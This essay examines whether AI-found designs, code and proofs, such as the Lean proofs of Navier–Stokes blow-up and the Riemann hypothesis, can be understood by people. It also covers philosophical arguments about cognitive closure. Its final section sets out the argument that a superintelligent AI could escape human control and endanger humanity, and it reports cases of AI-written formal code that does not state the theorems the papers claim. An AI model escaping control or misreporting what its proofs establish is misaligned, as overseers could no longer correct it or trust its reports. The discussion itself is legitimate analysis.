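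An engineer who saw only the wiring diagram would have predicted that removing the disconnected cells would change nothing. So nobody had foreseen the design, and an engineer could not have recognised how it worked from the diagram. In 1999 Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell published an analysis that explained much of the circuit's behaviour. They ruled out several candidates, including heat, for the physical effect that let it measure the length of a pulse, but they couldn't identify the effect. Few people seem to have looked for it since, so the lack of an explanation is weak evidence that humans can't understand it.

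### Detectors and radio chips

A gravitational wave is a tiny stretching and squeezing of space. Detectors pick it up by comparing laser light that has travelled along two long arms. In *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Physical Review X, 2025), Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari let a program arrange lasers, mirrors and other standard parts almost freely, and calculated how sensitive each arrangement would be. Several designs beat the best that people had proposed, and the most sensitive could survey up to 50 times as much of the universe. These results come from simulations, and nobody has built any of the designs.

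Physicists had not foreseen the AI's design, but they did come to understand it. The German magazine Spektrum was therefore too pessimistic when it summed up the story by writing that nobody grasps why the AI's solution works. Adhikari has described the program's first designs as a mess, without any sense of symmetry. The physicists spent months tidying one up, and found that its main novelty was an extra ring, three kilometres long, in which the light circulated before it reached the sensor. The ring reduced quantum noise by a method that Russian theorists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had put into practice. The team has published dozens of other designs for physicists to try to understand.

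The radio chips that Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton described in Nature Communications in 2024 are harder to explain in this way. Such chips guide signals through small metal structures, and engineers usually start from a familiar template and adjust it for days or weeks. Sengupta's group divided the metal into a grid of tiny squares, each either present or absent. They trained a neural network to predict how any pattern of squares would carry a signal, then used a program to search for a pattern that behaved as they wanted. The search took minutes. Sengupta said the resulting shapes look random and people can't really understand them. He also warned that some of the designs don't work and engineers still have to correct them.

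Engineers can predict how any pattern on these chips will behave by using the equations of electromagnetism, which James Clerk Maxwell published in the 1860s. In that sense, they understand the chips. But they lack a shorter explanation, such as that this strip blocks high frequencies and that one joins two parts of the circuit. Such an explanation may not exist. A grid of only 16 × 16 squares allows about 10⁷⁷ patterns, and the best of them may not divide into parts with separate jobs. People prefer designs that do, partly because they are easier to invent and repair, but a program can test whole patterns without dividing them into parts.

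### Code that engineers can't follow

By 2026 people were saying similar things about software. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Now Writing Code That Humans Can't Even Understand*, reports that OpenAI engineers showed Jordan Nanos of the research firm SemiAnalysis a GPU kernel that AI had written. A GPU kernel is a small program that tells a graphics chip how to carry out one part of an AI model's calculations. The engineers knew the hardware and the general concepts well, but Nanos thought they had no idea what this code did. He said it gave correct results and ran very fast. The founder of a company that speeds up software for chips also said that some engineers can no longer understand the code AI writes for them.

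These are second-hand impressions, and we can't tell from them whether anyone had tried hard to understand the code. Each instruction in a program has a defined effect, so given a week, an engineer could probably trace what a short program does. Nanos argued that people no longer need to think deeply about the code, because the AI can test it itself. Nobody has reported a serious attempt to explain this code, so the lack of an explanation may only mean that nobody has studied it closely.

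Leaving code unread is risky because tests cover only the cases somebody thought to try. A kernel may match a slower, simpler program on a million inputs and still fail on another.

### What a proof checker verifies

Mathematics has a stricter standard. A proof is a means of establishing that a statement is true, and a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Many mathematicians use a proof checker called Lean. Its core, a small program called the kernel, accepts a step only if fixed rules allow it, given the axioms and what the proof has already established. The kernel applies the same rules whether a step is profound or pointless, and whether a person or a machine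 wrote it.

So anyone who trusts Lean can know that a theorem is true without reading the proof. They still need to know that the theorem means what its name suggests. Lean has conventions that can mislead a careless author. For example, dividing any number by zero gives zero, and subtracting 5 from 3 also gives zero if the author has declared both to be natural numbers. An author might also state a theorem about every whole number above 5 and below 3. No such number exists, so Lean would accept a proof of any claim about them.

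Somebody also has to compare the code with its paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, warns that AI-written code needs several tests before people rely on it, and that nobody had yet run them systematically for the 722 papers OpenAI released in October. According to a passage of the post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), 290 theorems came with Lean code, but for around 38 of them the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never said that it did. One of those papers sets out to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only one of the paper's corollaries.

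The kernel can also have bugs. De Moura (2026), who created Lean, writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents have become very good at finding them. De Moura published two reports on such flaws in August, and by October Lean came with four additional checkers. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision, along with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem unless set theory is inconsistent. A translation of con-leche into another programming language guards against faults in the software that runs it. A false proof would now have to get past several checkers that have little code in common.

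None of these safeguards replaces a human reader of the statement. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes a proof that may not have had one. In November, Anthropic posted a proof, written by Claude and checked in Lean, that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, are different. According to the paper, only AI readers had judged whether its formal statements matched its claims in English.

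### Navier–Stokes: a correct theorem and a paper that taught little

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air flow. Engineers use them every day, but nobody knew whether a flow that starts smooth can "blow up", meaning that some quantity such as its speed becomes infinite after a finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that a smooth flow can blow up. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that a group of 10,000 AI agents found the proof using a model not available to the public.

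The agents worked for 88 hours and produced about 130 billion tokens of text, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). A token is about three quarters of an English word, so the text would fill around 200 million pages. At OpenAI's public prices, the tokens would have cost $6 million to $10 million. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) adds that the agents exchanged about 2.7 million messages, and that writing and checking the Lean proof took another 17 hours. The agents' final output was a 166-page paper and the Lean proof.

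The proof lets a smooth outside force act on the fluid, which the official wording of the prize problem allows in a proof of blow-up. But Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, stresses that mathematicians care more about the version without a force and expect it to be much harder. In November Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a proof of blow-up for that version too, again with a lot of help from AI.

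Few mathematicians doubted OpenAI's theorem, largely because of the Lean check, but they learned little from the paper. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said the paper "is not written for humans". Readers can't tell from it which parts are important, which are routine, or how an idea connects to anything else. He thought it could help the field after serious rewriting.

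The Lean proof doesn't show that the written argument is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the two in October and found that they differ. In a small example of the problem, they gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof rewrote the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the original expression equals 1 and the rewritten one equals −1. When they asked the chatbot to put this proof into Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean accepted a valid proof of a true theorem even though the original proof was wrong.

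OpenAI's paper and code differ in subtler ways. The paper bounds the derivatives of one function using four more derivatives of another. The closest theorem in the Lean code uses five more, so it is weaker. The paper also bounds an effect of the fluid's pressure, but the code proves a different bound by a substantially different argument.

Neither example is evidence of an error, and Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. In the first case, the written version looks right, because four extra derivatives are enough to make the relevant sum finite. But the Lean check covers the theorem, not the 166 pages, so a mathematician who studies the paper to learn why the fluid blows up can be no more certain of any particular page than in any other unrefereed manuscript. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity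 in mathematical prose, a task harder than Turing's halting problem. This result concerns all possible texts, so a careful team could still translate this one faithfully.

The Navier–Stokes proof was therefore unexplained only in a mild sense. People had an explanation, but it was bad and nobody had certified it. They also had a better explanation of a closely related result. Buckmaster had rushed out his and Alpöge's preliminary results after hearing of OpenAI's. He admitted that these weren't very well written either, but said that at least the introduction contained all the key ideas.

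### The Riemann hypothesis: 17 million lines and no paper

There are 78,498 prime numbers below a million, and a classical formula overestimates that count by about 130. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that the formula's error in counting the primes below x never grows much faster than √x. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number as input and encodes how the primes are distributed. According to the hypothesis, every input at which the function equals zero lies on the line where the real part is ½, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

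Alpöge released a proof on November 20, 2026, after about six weeks of work with Claude. He published it as a four-page note and a Lean archive, without a paper. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that the archive has 175,187 files containing about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. Alpöge wrote in the note that he hadn't yet mastered large parts of the argument. He and Claude had drafted a prose version, but he chose not to publish it because it ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take 68 years to read at ten pages a day.

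Checking the proof took about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expresses "full confidence" in the proof for four reasons. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the formal statement, which was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools had confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly the theorem stated in Mathlib. And several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted the proof.

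People had to read very little. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reproduces the formal statement, which takes up two lines. In words, if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither a trivial zero nor 1, then the real part of s is ½. The statement excludes 1 because the actual zeta function is infinite there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere. A number theorist can check the statement and the definition of the zeta function behind it in a few minutes. The exported proof is about 62 gigabytes, and con-leche accepted it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

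By the standard set earlier, this proof is the clearest example so far of a means that nobody can explain. Everyone who followed the checks could be sure that it worked, but as Maier notes, nobody could explain it from beginning to end, including the man who released it.

People do know roughly how it works. In the twentieth century, Sergei Stepanov found a new way to prove an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for certain curves. His method uses polynomials that are zero many times at the same point, as x³ is at x = 0. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this repeated vanishing. Alpöge steered the work toward a setting where something similar might be possible. Claude's decisive idea was to imitate the repetition with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum that involves the primes up to a million, the chain would have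 about a thousand lifts.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components. Nearly all the difficulty lies in one estimate, an upper bound on certain sums over primes. The hypothesis follows from that bound by well-understood methods.

Two more substantial attempts to make the proof readable came within a week. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide in the style of classical number theory, written with the help of three AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from the central estimate, reduces that estimate to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright, and lists what remains to be written up. On November 25 Luke Sernau and his Anthropic colleagues, again with Claude's help, released a rewrite of the Lean code that proves the same theorems in far less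 space. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, and the one meant for reading has about 300,000. Rubinstein reports that six checkers accepted the compact edition.

### Results that people could follow

Other AI discoveries of 2026 were easy to check by hand or short enough to study. In July Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The conjecture concerns polynomial formulas that send each point of a space to a point in the same space. According to the conjecture, if the formulas stretch or shrink small volumes by the same factor everywhere, they never send two different points to the same place. The counterexample consists of three formulas that meet this condition but send two points to the same place. One can check it with routine algebra, by working out the factor and finding two such points.

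Liu records that a proof checker confirmed the counterexample within a day. That same month, the mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. It was therefore an unforeseen means that people understood soon after they saw it. It settles the question in three or more dimensions, but the two-dimensional case that most interests experts is still open.

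A discovery from August is an even clearer example of a result that can be checked without being explained. Alpöge and two others, again with Claude's help, found a Hadamard matrix of order 668. This is a grid of 668 rows and 668 columns of plus and minus signs, in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Nobody had known whether one of that size existed. A computer can compare all 222,778 pairs of rows in about a second, but the comparison doesn't explain why the pattern works. Four other mathematicians later analysed its structure.

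On December 2 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that solves the invariant subspace problem. An invariant subspace is a part of a space that a transformation never moves points out of, such as the axis of a spinning globe. The problem was whether every transformation of a certain kind has one, even when the space has infinitely many dimensions, and the paper constructs a transformation that doesn't. According to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed proof checkers. The paper may be very hard to follow, but it is short enough for a specialist to read in full.

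A new idea doesn't necessarily make a proof unreadable. One example is OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which shows that many problems are hard even to approximate. Aaronson reported that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. An expert must understand a good deal about a construction to recognise that it is new, so the new idea didn't make this proof unreadable, at least for somebody who knew the field that well.

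### New ideas, length or bad writing?

A proof may be hard to understand because its ideas are new and deep, because it is very long, or because its author wrote it badly. Only the first reason would suggest that a machine had found ideas that people struggle to understand.

The Navier–Stokes paper is hard to understand mostly because it is badly written. Mathematicians had expected this to be the next great problem to be solved, and people were already close. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) traces Buckmaster and Alpöge's work back to a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI, or its agents, knew which approach he and Alpöge were taking. OpenAI denies using their prompts or proofs. If OpenAI's approach is as similar to theirs as he thinks, a few people already knew the main ideas, and the paper made those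 ideas hard to find.

Haste made this worse. Computational Complexity observes that researchers had begun to use Lean to claim theorems before writing them up in a form others can follow. Some of OpenAI's October papers also had plain mistakes. The company withdrew three of them within days and revised fourteen, and Liu reports that a program he helped build found mistakes in all eleven that his team examined. A reader who gets stuck on one of these papers may have reached an error.

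For the Riemann hypothesis, the first obstacle was length, much of it unnecessary. Alpöge suspected that he had built many odd and inefficient choices into the argument, and expected others to simplify it massively. He was right about the code, since Sernau's compact edition, posted five days later, is about 220 times shorter than the original, and even the edition meant for reading is more than 50 times shorter. The unpublished prose version also seems to have been needlessly long. Alpöge said that its first theorem opens by explaining that a number different from ½ is either greater or smaller than ½.

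Formal proofs are also much longer than ordinary ones, because they spell out steps that any mathematician would skip. The ratio between the two lengths is called the de Bruijn factor, and a commenter on the blog Computational Complexity put it at around 1,000 for some results about Turing machines that AI had helped to formalise. The number of lines in a Lean proof is therefore a poor guide to how much there is to understand. In the same month as the Navier–Stokes announcement, Anthropic finished a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, whose proof mathematicians have understood since the 1990s.

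Length is only part of the difficulty. At 40 lines to a page, the compact edition would still fill 1,900 pages, and compressing code doesn't necessarily make it clearer. Rubinstein's guide covers the familiar parts of the argument but leaves the thirteen hypotheses around the new estimate to the Lean code. The proof also draws on many areas of number theory, and few people know all of them well. Alpöge, who had planned since his student days to work on the problem, says that parts of the proof are outside his expertise. So the proof does seem to have a core that is hard because of its ideas, or at least because a reader would need so many of them at once.

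At the beginning of December 2026 the Riemann proof was only two weeks old, and the history of long proofs gives some reason to expect that this core will shrink too. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini published a 500-page argument that no general formula of the usual kind can solve equations of the fifth degree. Most mathematicians ignored the argument, which had a gap. In 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved the same thing in six pages. But proofs don't always get so much shorter. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken showed that four colours are enough for any map, by having a computer check a huge number of cases. Mathematicians understand the strategy, but half a century later they still have no proof that avoids the long list of cases.

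## Are some means closed to human understanding for good?

Philosophers debated permanent limits on the human mind long before AI produced a proof that nobody could explain from beginning to end. They mostly asked whether there are facts about nature that people could never understand, such as how the brain produces consciousness. Their arguments also apply to means, because a means is unexplainable only if no human could ever understand why it works.

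### Problems and mysteries

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which people haven't solved yet but could, from mysteries, which they could never solve. He compares people to rats, which can learn many kinds of maze but can't be trained to run one that requires turning right at every prime-numbered fork. A rat's brain makes some mazes easy to learn and others impossible. The human brain is also a biological organ, so Chomsky expects it to have similar limits.

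In "Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?" (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn gave this idea a definition. A mind is cognitively closed to a property if none of its ways of forming concepts could lead it to grasp that property. Dogs, for example, are closed to the properties of electrons. McGinn argued that people are closed to whatever property of the brain produces consciousness. Introspection acquaints them with their experiences but not with their brain cells. Their senses and instruments reveal the cells, but nothing they observe there requires the idea of experience to explain it. He concluded that neither method could produce the concept that connects experiences to brain cells.

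McGinn later suggested a more general reason. People understand a thing by breaking it into simple parts and finding the rules by which the parts combine, so anything that can't be broken down this way will baffle them. The radio chips from Princeton can be broken down this way, though they may not look it, because they consist of tiny squares that obey known equations.

### A true theory that nobody grasps

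Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, reply that McGinn confuses having a true theory with being able to grasp it. Quantum mechanics describes particles that are in two places at once. Perhaps nobody can really imagine this, but physicists use the equations to predict accurately what the particles will do. Conversely, medieval astronomers had an excellent grasp of Ptolemy's system, in which the Sun goes round the Earth, but it was false. McGinn's evidence is that the link between brain and mind strikes people as miraculous or eerie. Vlerick and Boudry argue this shows at most that people will never feel they grasp the correct theory, though they could still discover it.

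This answers McGinn well but is less reassuring about means. The basic equation of quantum mechanics fits on one line, and a student can learn to calculate with it in a year. If the only true theory of some device ran to millions of lines inside a computer, it would be hard to say that people had it in the same sense. Vlerick and Boudry also say that they have refuted one argument for closure and haven't shown that the human mind is open to everything.

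In an earlier paper, *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, Vlerick (2014) objected that arguments for closure tend to be based on what the mind can do without help, while their conclusions are about what it can do with help. Hardly anyone can multiply two 50-digit numbers in their head, but a patient schoolchild can do it on paper. Writing, instruments and other people's work extend what a person can find out.

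But a chimpanzee gets very little from pencil and paper, because tools extend a mind only as far as it can use them. So despite Vlerick's objection, the human mind may still have a limit of its own, even with all its tools.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that human understanding has no permanent limits. He calls humans universal explainers, meaning that they can understand anything that anyone can explain. The part of his argument that rests on computers has four steps.

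1. A computer that can run any program can, with enough time and memory, do whatever any other computer can do.
2. Brains obey the laws of physics, so understanding something is a kind of computation.
3. A person with enough time and paper can carry out any computation.
4. A superintelligence could therefore be ahead of people only in speed and memory, and people can add to both with technology.

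Deutsch compares the belief in explanations that people could never grasp, even with such help, to a belief in the supernatural.

The third step is the weak point. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined sitting in a room with a rulebook that told him which Chinese characters to write in reply to any others. People outside would think they were corresponding with a Chinese speaker, but Searle wouldn't understand a word. One common reply is that the whole system of man, rulebook and notes understands Chinese. Even if that is right, it doesn't help Deutsch, because the man inside the system still can't read the letters.

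Being able to simulate any computation with pen and paper is not enough for understanding. Some machines that can run any program need only about two dozen rules. Suppose a trainer taught a chimpanzee to follow those rules with coloured tokens. Given enough tokens and time, the chimpanzee could carry out every calculation in quantum mechanics, but nobody would say that it understood quantum mechanics. Simulating by hand is also impractically slow. A person doing one operation a second would need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of work by a chip that does 10¹⁵ operations a second.

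Deutsch has a second reason, which doesn't depend on simulation. People guess at things they can't see, then criticise and improve their guesses, which rats don't do. Since the scientific revolution, this method has explained one supposed mystery after another. That record is impressive but biased, because every explanation in a library is one that some person understood, so the library could never contain a counterexample. The discoveries that AI began to make in large numbers in 2026 are probably the first large collection without this bias.

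### Explanations too long for a lifetime

Deutsch accepts that speed and memory limit people at any given time. Someone who read 300 words a minute for eight hours a day over 60 years would get through about 3 billion words. Logicians can prove that some theorems with short statements have only longer proofs than that. In any standard system of axioms, no limit on proof length that can be calculated from the length of a statement holds for every theorem. If one did, a program could decide whether any statement was a theorem by trying every proof up to that length, and Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no program can do this.

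But many of those proofs would also be too long for any machine to find, so the ones that matter here are short enough for a machine to find but too long for a person to read. The gap between those limits is already wide. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem wrote as much text as a person could read in about 30 such lifetimes, though their final paper is far shorter.

When an explanation is too long for one person, a group can divide it up. The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, took about a hundred mathematicians and more than 10,000 pages. Hardly anyone has mastered all of it, and a few ageing specialists have spent decades writing a shorter version so that the knowledge isn't lost when they die. But a group can divide an explanation only if its parts are fairly independent. Reading a thousand pages is merely tedious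 if each page depends only on the one before. If each page depended on a hundred others, a reader would have to keep all of them in mind, and psychologists estimate that people can hold only about four unrelated items at once. Experts get round this by learning to treat several items as one, as a chess player sees a castled king rather than five pieces, but that takes years of practice.

So human understanding can have a practical limit even if Deutsch is right that it has none in principle, because no one lives long enough to learn an explanation that takes 200 years.

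### Can people know a result whose proof no one can survey?

The computer's part of the 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem covered nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and took more than 1,000 hours. In "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance" (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians had until then been able to survey a proof, meaning read it through and check it in full. Nobody could survey this one, so anyone who accepted the theorem was relying partly on evidence that a machine had worked properly, much as a physicist relies on an experiment.

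Tymoczko imagined a society of Martian mathematicians that includes a genius called Simon. At first Simon proves his results. Later he announces some without proof, and his colleagues are so impressed that they begin to accept "Simon says" as a reason in their proofs. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer has the same form. The difference is that people have good reasons to trust the computer, because they know how it works.

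The philosopher Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people survey a proof to find out that it is one, and that an argument can be a proof even if nobody can survey it. Mathematicians also rely on fallible evidence when they read a long proof by hand, because they have to trust their memory of earlier pages and often a colleague's word. In 2005 Georges Gonthier used a proof checker to verify the whole four-colour proof, including the computer's part. When several independent checkers accept a proof, the evidence for its theorem is better than for most theorems whose proofs have only been read by people.

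People can therefore know such a result. But the Martians who accept Simon's word learn only that a theorem is true, as does anyone who knows the Riemann hypothesis only from the proof checkers. Tymoczko's argument was about knowledge and leaves open whether there is always something more to understand.

### Processes with no shortcut

Sometimes there may be nothing more to understand. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome with less work than running it. His best-known example, Rule 30, is a pattern of black and white cells that grows one row at a time from a single black cell. Each new cell depends on the three cells above it. It is black if exactly one of two conditions holds: the left cell is black, or at least one of the other two is. Writing 1 for black and 0 for white, the middle column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0,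 1, 1 and continues with no obvious pattern. Wolfram conjectured that there is no quick way to find the colour of the millionth cell in that column.

An irreducible process can have a short description, even though the work of running it can't be shortened. The rule for this one takes three sentences. Wolfram's claims about particular examples are mostly conjectures, but computer scientists proved in the 1960s that some problems can be solved by a program within a given time but not much faster by any program.

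An engineer might run a billion steps of such a process and find that a certain design works. She could explain any single step, but her only explanation of why the design works would be the run itself. A superintelligence would be in the same position. Vlerick and Boudry's definition of cognitive closure excludes this case, because the limit comes from the process and not from the mind studying it.

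One chess endgame may be permanently beyond human understanding. In 1991 a program by Lewis Stiller found a six-piece endgame in which the stronger side needs more than 200 perfect moves to force a decisive capture. The program worked backwards from every possible ending and produced a table of best moves without reasons. The chess writer Tim Krabbé thought that a grandmaster understood these moves no better than someone who had learned the game the day before. Yet in the 1990s the grandmaster John Nunn studied similar tables for simpler endgames and extracted principles that players can use. The longer endgame may have no such principles, or nobody may have studied it hard enough to find them.

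### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Researchers can also test the question directly by trying to teach people something that only a machine has learned. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) did this with chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

AlphaZero's neural network turns each position into thousands of numbers. Schut and colleagues compared lines of play that AlphaZero rated highly with lines it had searched and rated lower. They looked for a set of weights for these numbers, most of them zero, that gave the better line a higher score than the worse one at every step. They treated each set as a candidate concept, meaning an idea that AlphaZero's plan might be based on.

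Many candidate concepts were useless or already familiar, so the team filtered them twice. For each one, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions that illustrated the concept. They trained it on some of these positions, tested it on others, and kept only the concepts it learned, which removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1 percent of the rest because the patterns in human games could account for them about as well as the patterns in AlphaZero's games.

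The pupils were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each worked on puzzles illustrating three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each round. They first tried the puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

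| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The overall success rate rose from 25 to 47 percent. Scores went up on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, most players would develop the bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first attacks with it, which provokes a black pawn to advance, and only then retreats it to the natural square. A few moves later White gives up the queen for two lesser pieces and has the better position, because the pawn's advance has weakened Black's king. If the pawn had not advanced, White would have a losing position. Anyone who plays chess can follow this explanation, but it is much harder to say what this puzzle has in common with the others that illustrate the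 same concept. Schut and colleagues admit that their own descriptions may not capture it fully. The grandmaster who studied this concept still improved from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

Four players is a very small sample. If the lessons had no effect and each player was equally likely to do better or worse, all four would still improve one time in 16. The study also had no comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the champions may just have learned to look for stranger moves, although they think players this strong do that anyway. They call the result a proof of concept, which is fair. The result makes it likely that people can learn some ideas that a machine found first.

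The study is much less informative about whether people can learn all of them, because the team kept only concepts that had proved teachable. People might also have been able to learn the 97.6 percent that the team discarded, many of which were probably old ideas or applied to only one position.

Other studies of chess programs have had mixed results. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many human concepts in the program's network, though it had never seen a human game. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another program that plays at grandmaster level. They detected ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy in the early layers of its network, but only 50 to 65 percent in the deeper layers, which contribute most to its strength. The deeper layers may contain ideas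 that people lack, or they may store familiar ideas in a form that the test couldn't detect. People can still learn from a program without thinking in its format. Carter, in *The Legibility Problem*, notes that today's top grandmasters, who study chess programs' lines extensively, are stronger than any earlier generation.

### Machine hermeneutics

Hermeneutics is the study of how to interpret texts, originally scripture. In Ted Chiang's story "The Evolution of Human Science", enhanced "metahumans" have left ordinary scientists so far behind that the scientists give up original research and try to interpret the metahumans' devices and experiments (recounted in 4gravitons, *Science as Hermeneutics*, 2020). In *Toward Practical Hermeneutics of Fourth Paradigm AI for Science*, Liu and Mitcham (2024) propose applying hermeneutics to the knowledge AI produces.

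In late 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted that a discipline of "machine hermeneutics" would emerge to explain science done by machines. A short Chinese news item, *Anthropic预言机器诠释学将诞生 人机理解新挑战* (2026) ("Anthropic predicts the birth of machine hermeneutics"), summarises the prediction and a story Clark wrote about it, set in 2033. In the story, people must explain every machine discovery before anyone may use it. This becomes harder once the machines use their new ideas to build instruments and use those instruments to make further discoveries, because people then have to understand every step. To learn faster, specialists walk through buildings that represent abstract ideas in physical form, such as a giant model of a transistor. One researcher walks ten kilometres along a corridor that traces the path of plasma in a fusion reactor. The method works, but the specialists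 begin to suspect that it is training them to think like machines.

A story isn't evidence, and Clark's prediction doesn't depend on cognitive closure. In his newsletter *Import AI 480*, Clark defines the singularity as the period when science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of them. He thinks this period has begun. His example is a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. The conjecture had been open since 2008, and an AI system had a complete proof by the third day of its run.

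People could fall further behind every year even if they could understand each discovery. If a small team needed a month to digest each of OpenAI's 722 October papers, that release alone would keep 60 teams busy for a year. AI could also help write the explanations, as it did for the Riemann proof, so the backlog need not grow as fast as the discoveries.

### Telling slow understanding from none

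A single good explanation is enough to prove that a means was never closed to people, but it is much harder to prove that no such explanation exists. Almost all long strings of digits have no description shorter than themselves. In the 1970s, however, the mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that any consistent set of axioms has a length limit beyond which it can't prove this about any particular string. So even if a machine's enormous explanation were the shortest possible, we might be unable to prove it.

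The evidence will therefore have to come mostly from attempts to teach people these means. In a serious attempt, researchers would give the best specialists years of study, computers and AI tutors, and then test their understanding by asking what would happen if something changed. Someone who has only memorised AlphaZero's queen sacrifice will try it again in similar positions, without knowing that it fails if the black pawn hasn't moved.

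If understanding is merely slow, explanations should get shorter over the years, more people should be able to learn them, and specialists' predictions should improve. If a means is closed to people, progress should stop even with more time and better tools. Progress can also stop because the lessons are bad or because people lose interest. To rule out bad lessons, researchers could give the same ones to a weaker AI that doesn't yet know the idea, as Schut and colleagues did when they filtered their concepts. If weaker AIs kept learning ideas that motivated experts failed to learn after years of trying, that would be the strongest evidence for closure anyone could reasonably expect. The four champions had limited time to study, so the drop in their scores on two concepts is not evidence of this kind.

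## Would an AI this good at means also question its goals?

An AI that could find means nobody had thought of might also ask whether its goal was worth pursuing, as people sometimes do. Müller and Cannon think an AI clever enough to escape human control would ask this. They think the usual argument that AI could wipe out humanity leaves out this possibility, and they use the term "instrumental intelligence" to explain where they think the argument goes wrong.

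### One word with two meanings

In outline, the usual argument runs as follows.

1. People may well build a superintelligent AI, and it would be out of their control.
2. An AI of any intelligence can have any goal.
3. A superintelligent AI therefore puts humanity's existence at risk.

The second premise is the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first, it has to mean general intelligence, the full range of human mental abilities and more, because a program that excels only at Go can't escape human control. In the second, it has to mean instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to whatever goal the agent already has. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the argument is invalid.

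Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" in both premises. If both are about general intelligence, the second looks doubtful. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see it as a waste of a life, take up something else and stick to it. An AI that greatly exceeded people in nearly every mental ability should be able to do the same, and anyone who disagrees has to explain why. If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the first is hard to defend. AlphaGo and AlphaZero already find better moves than any human, yet they pose no threat to humanity, because they can't reason about anything except the game.

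### The chess computer that leaves the board

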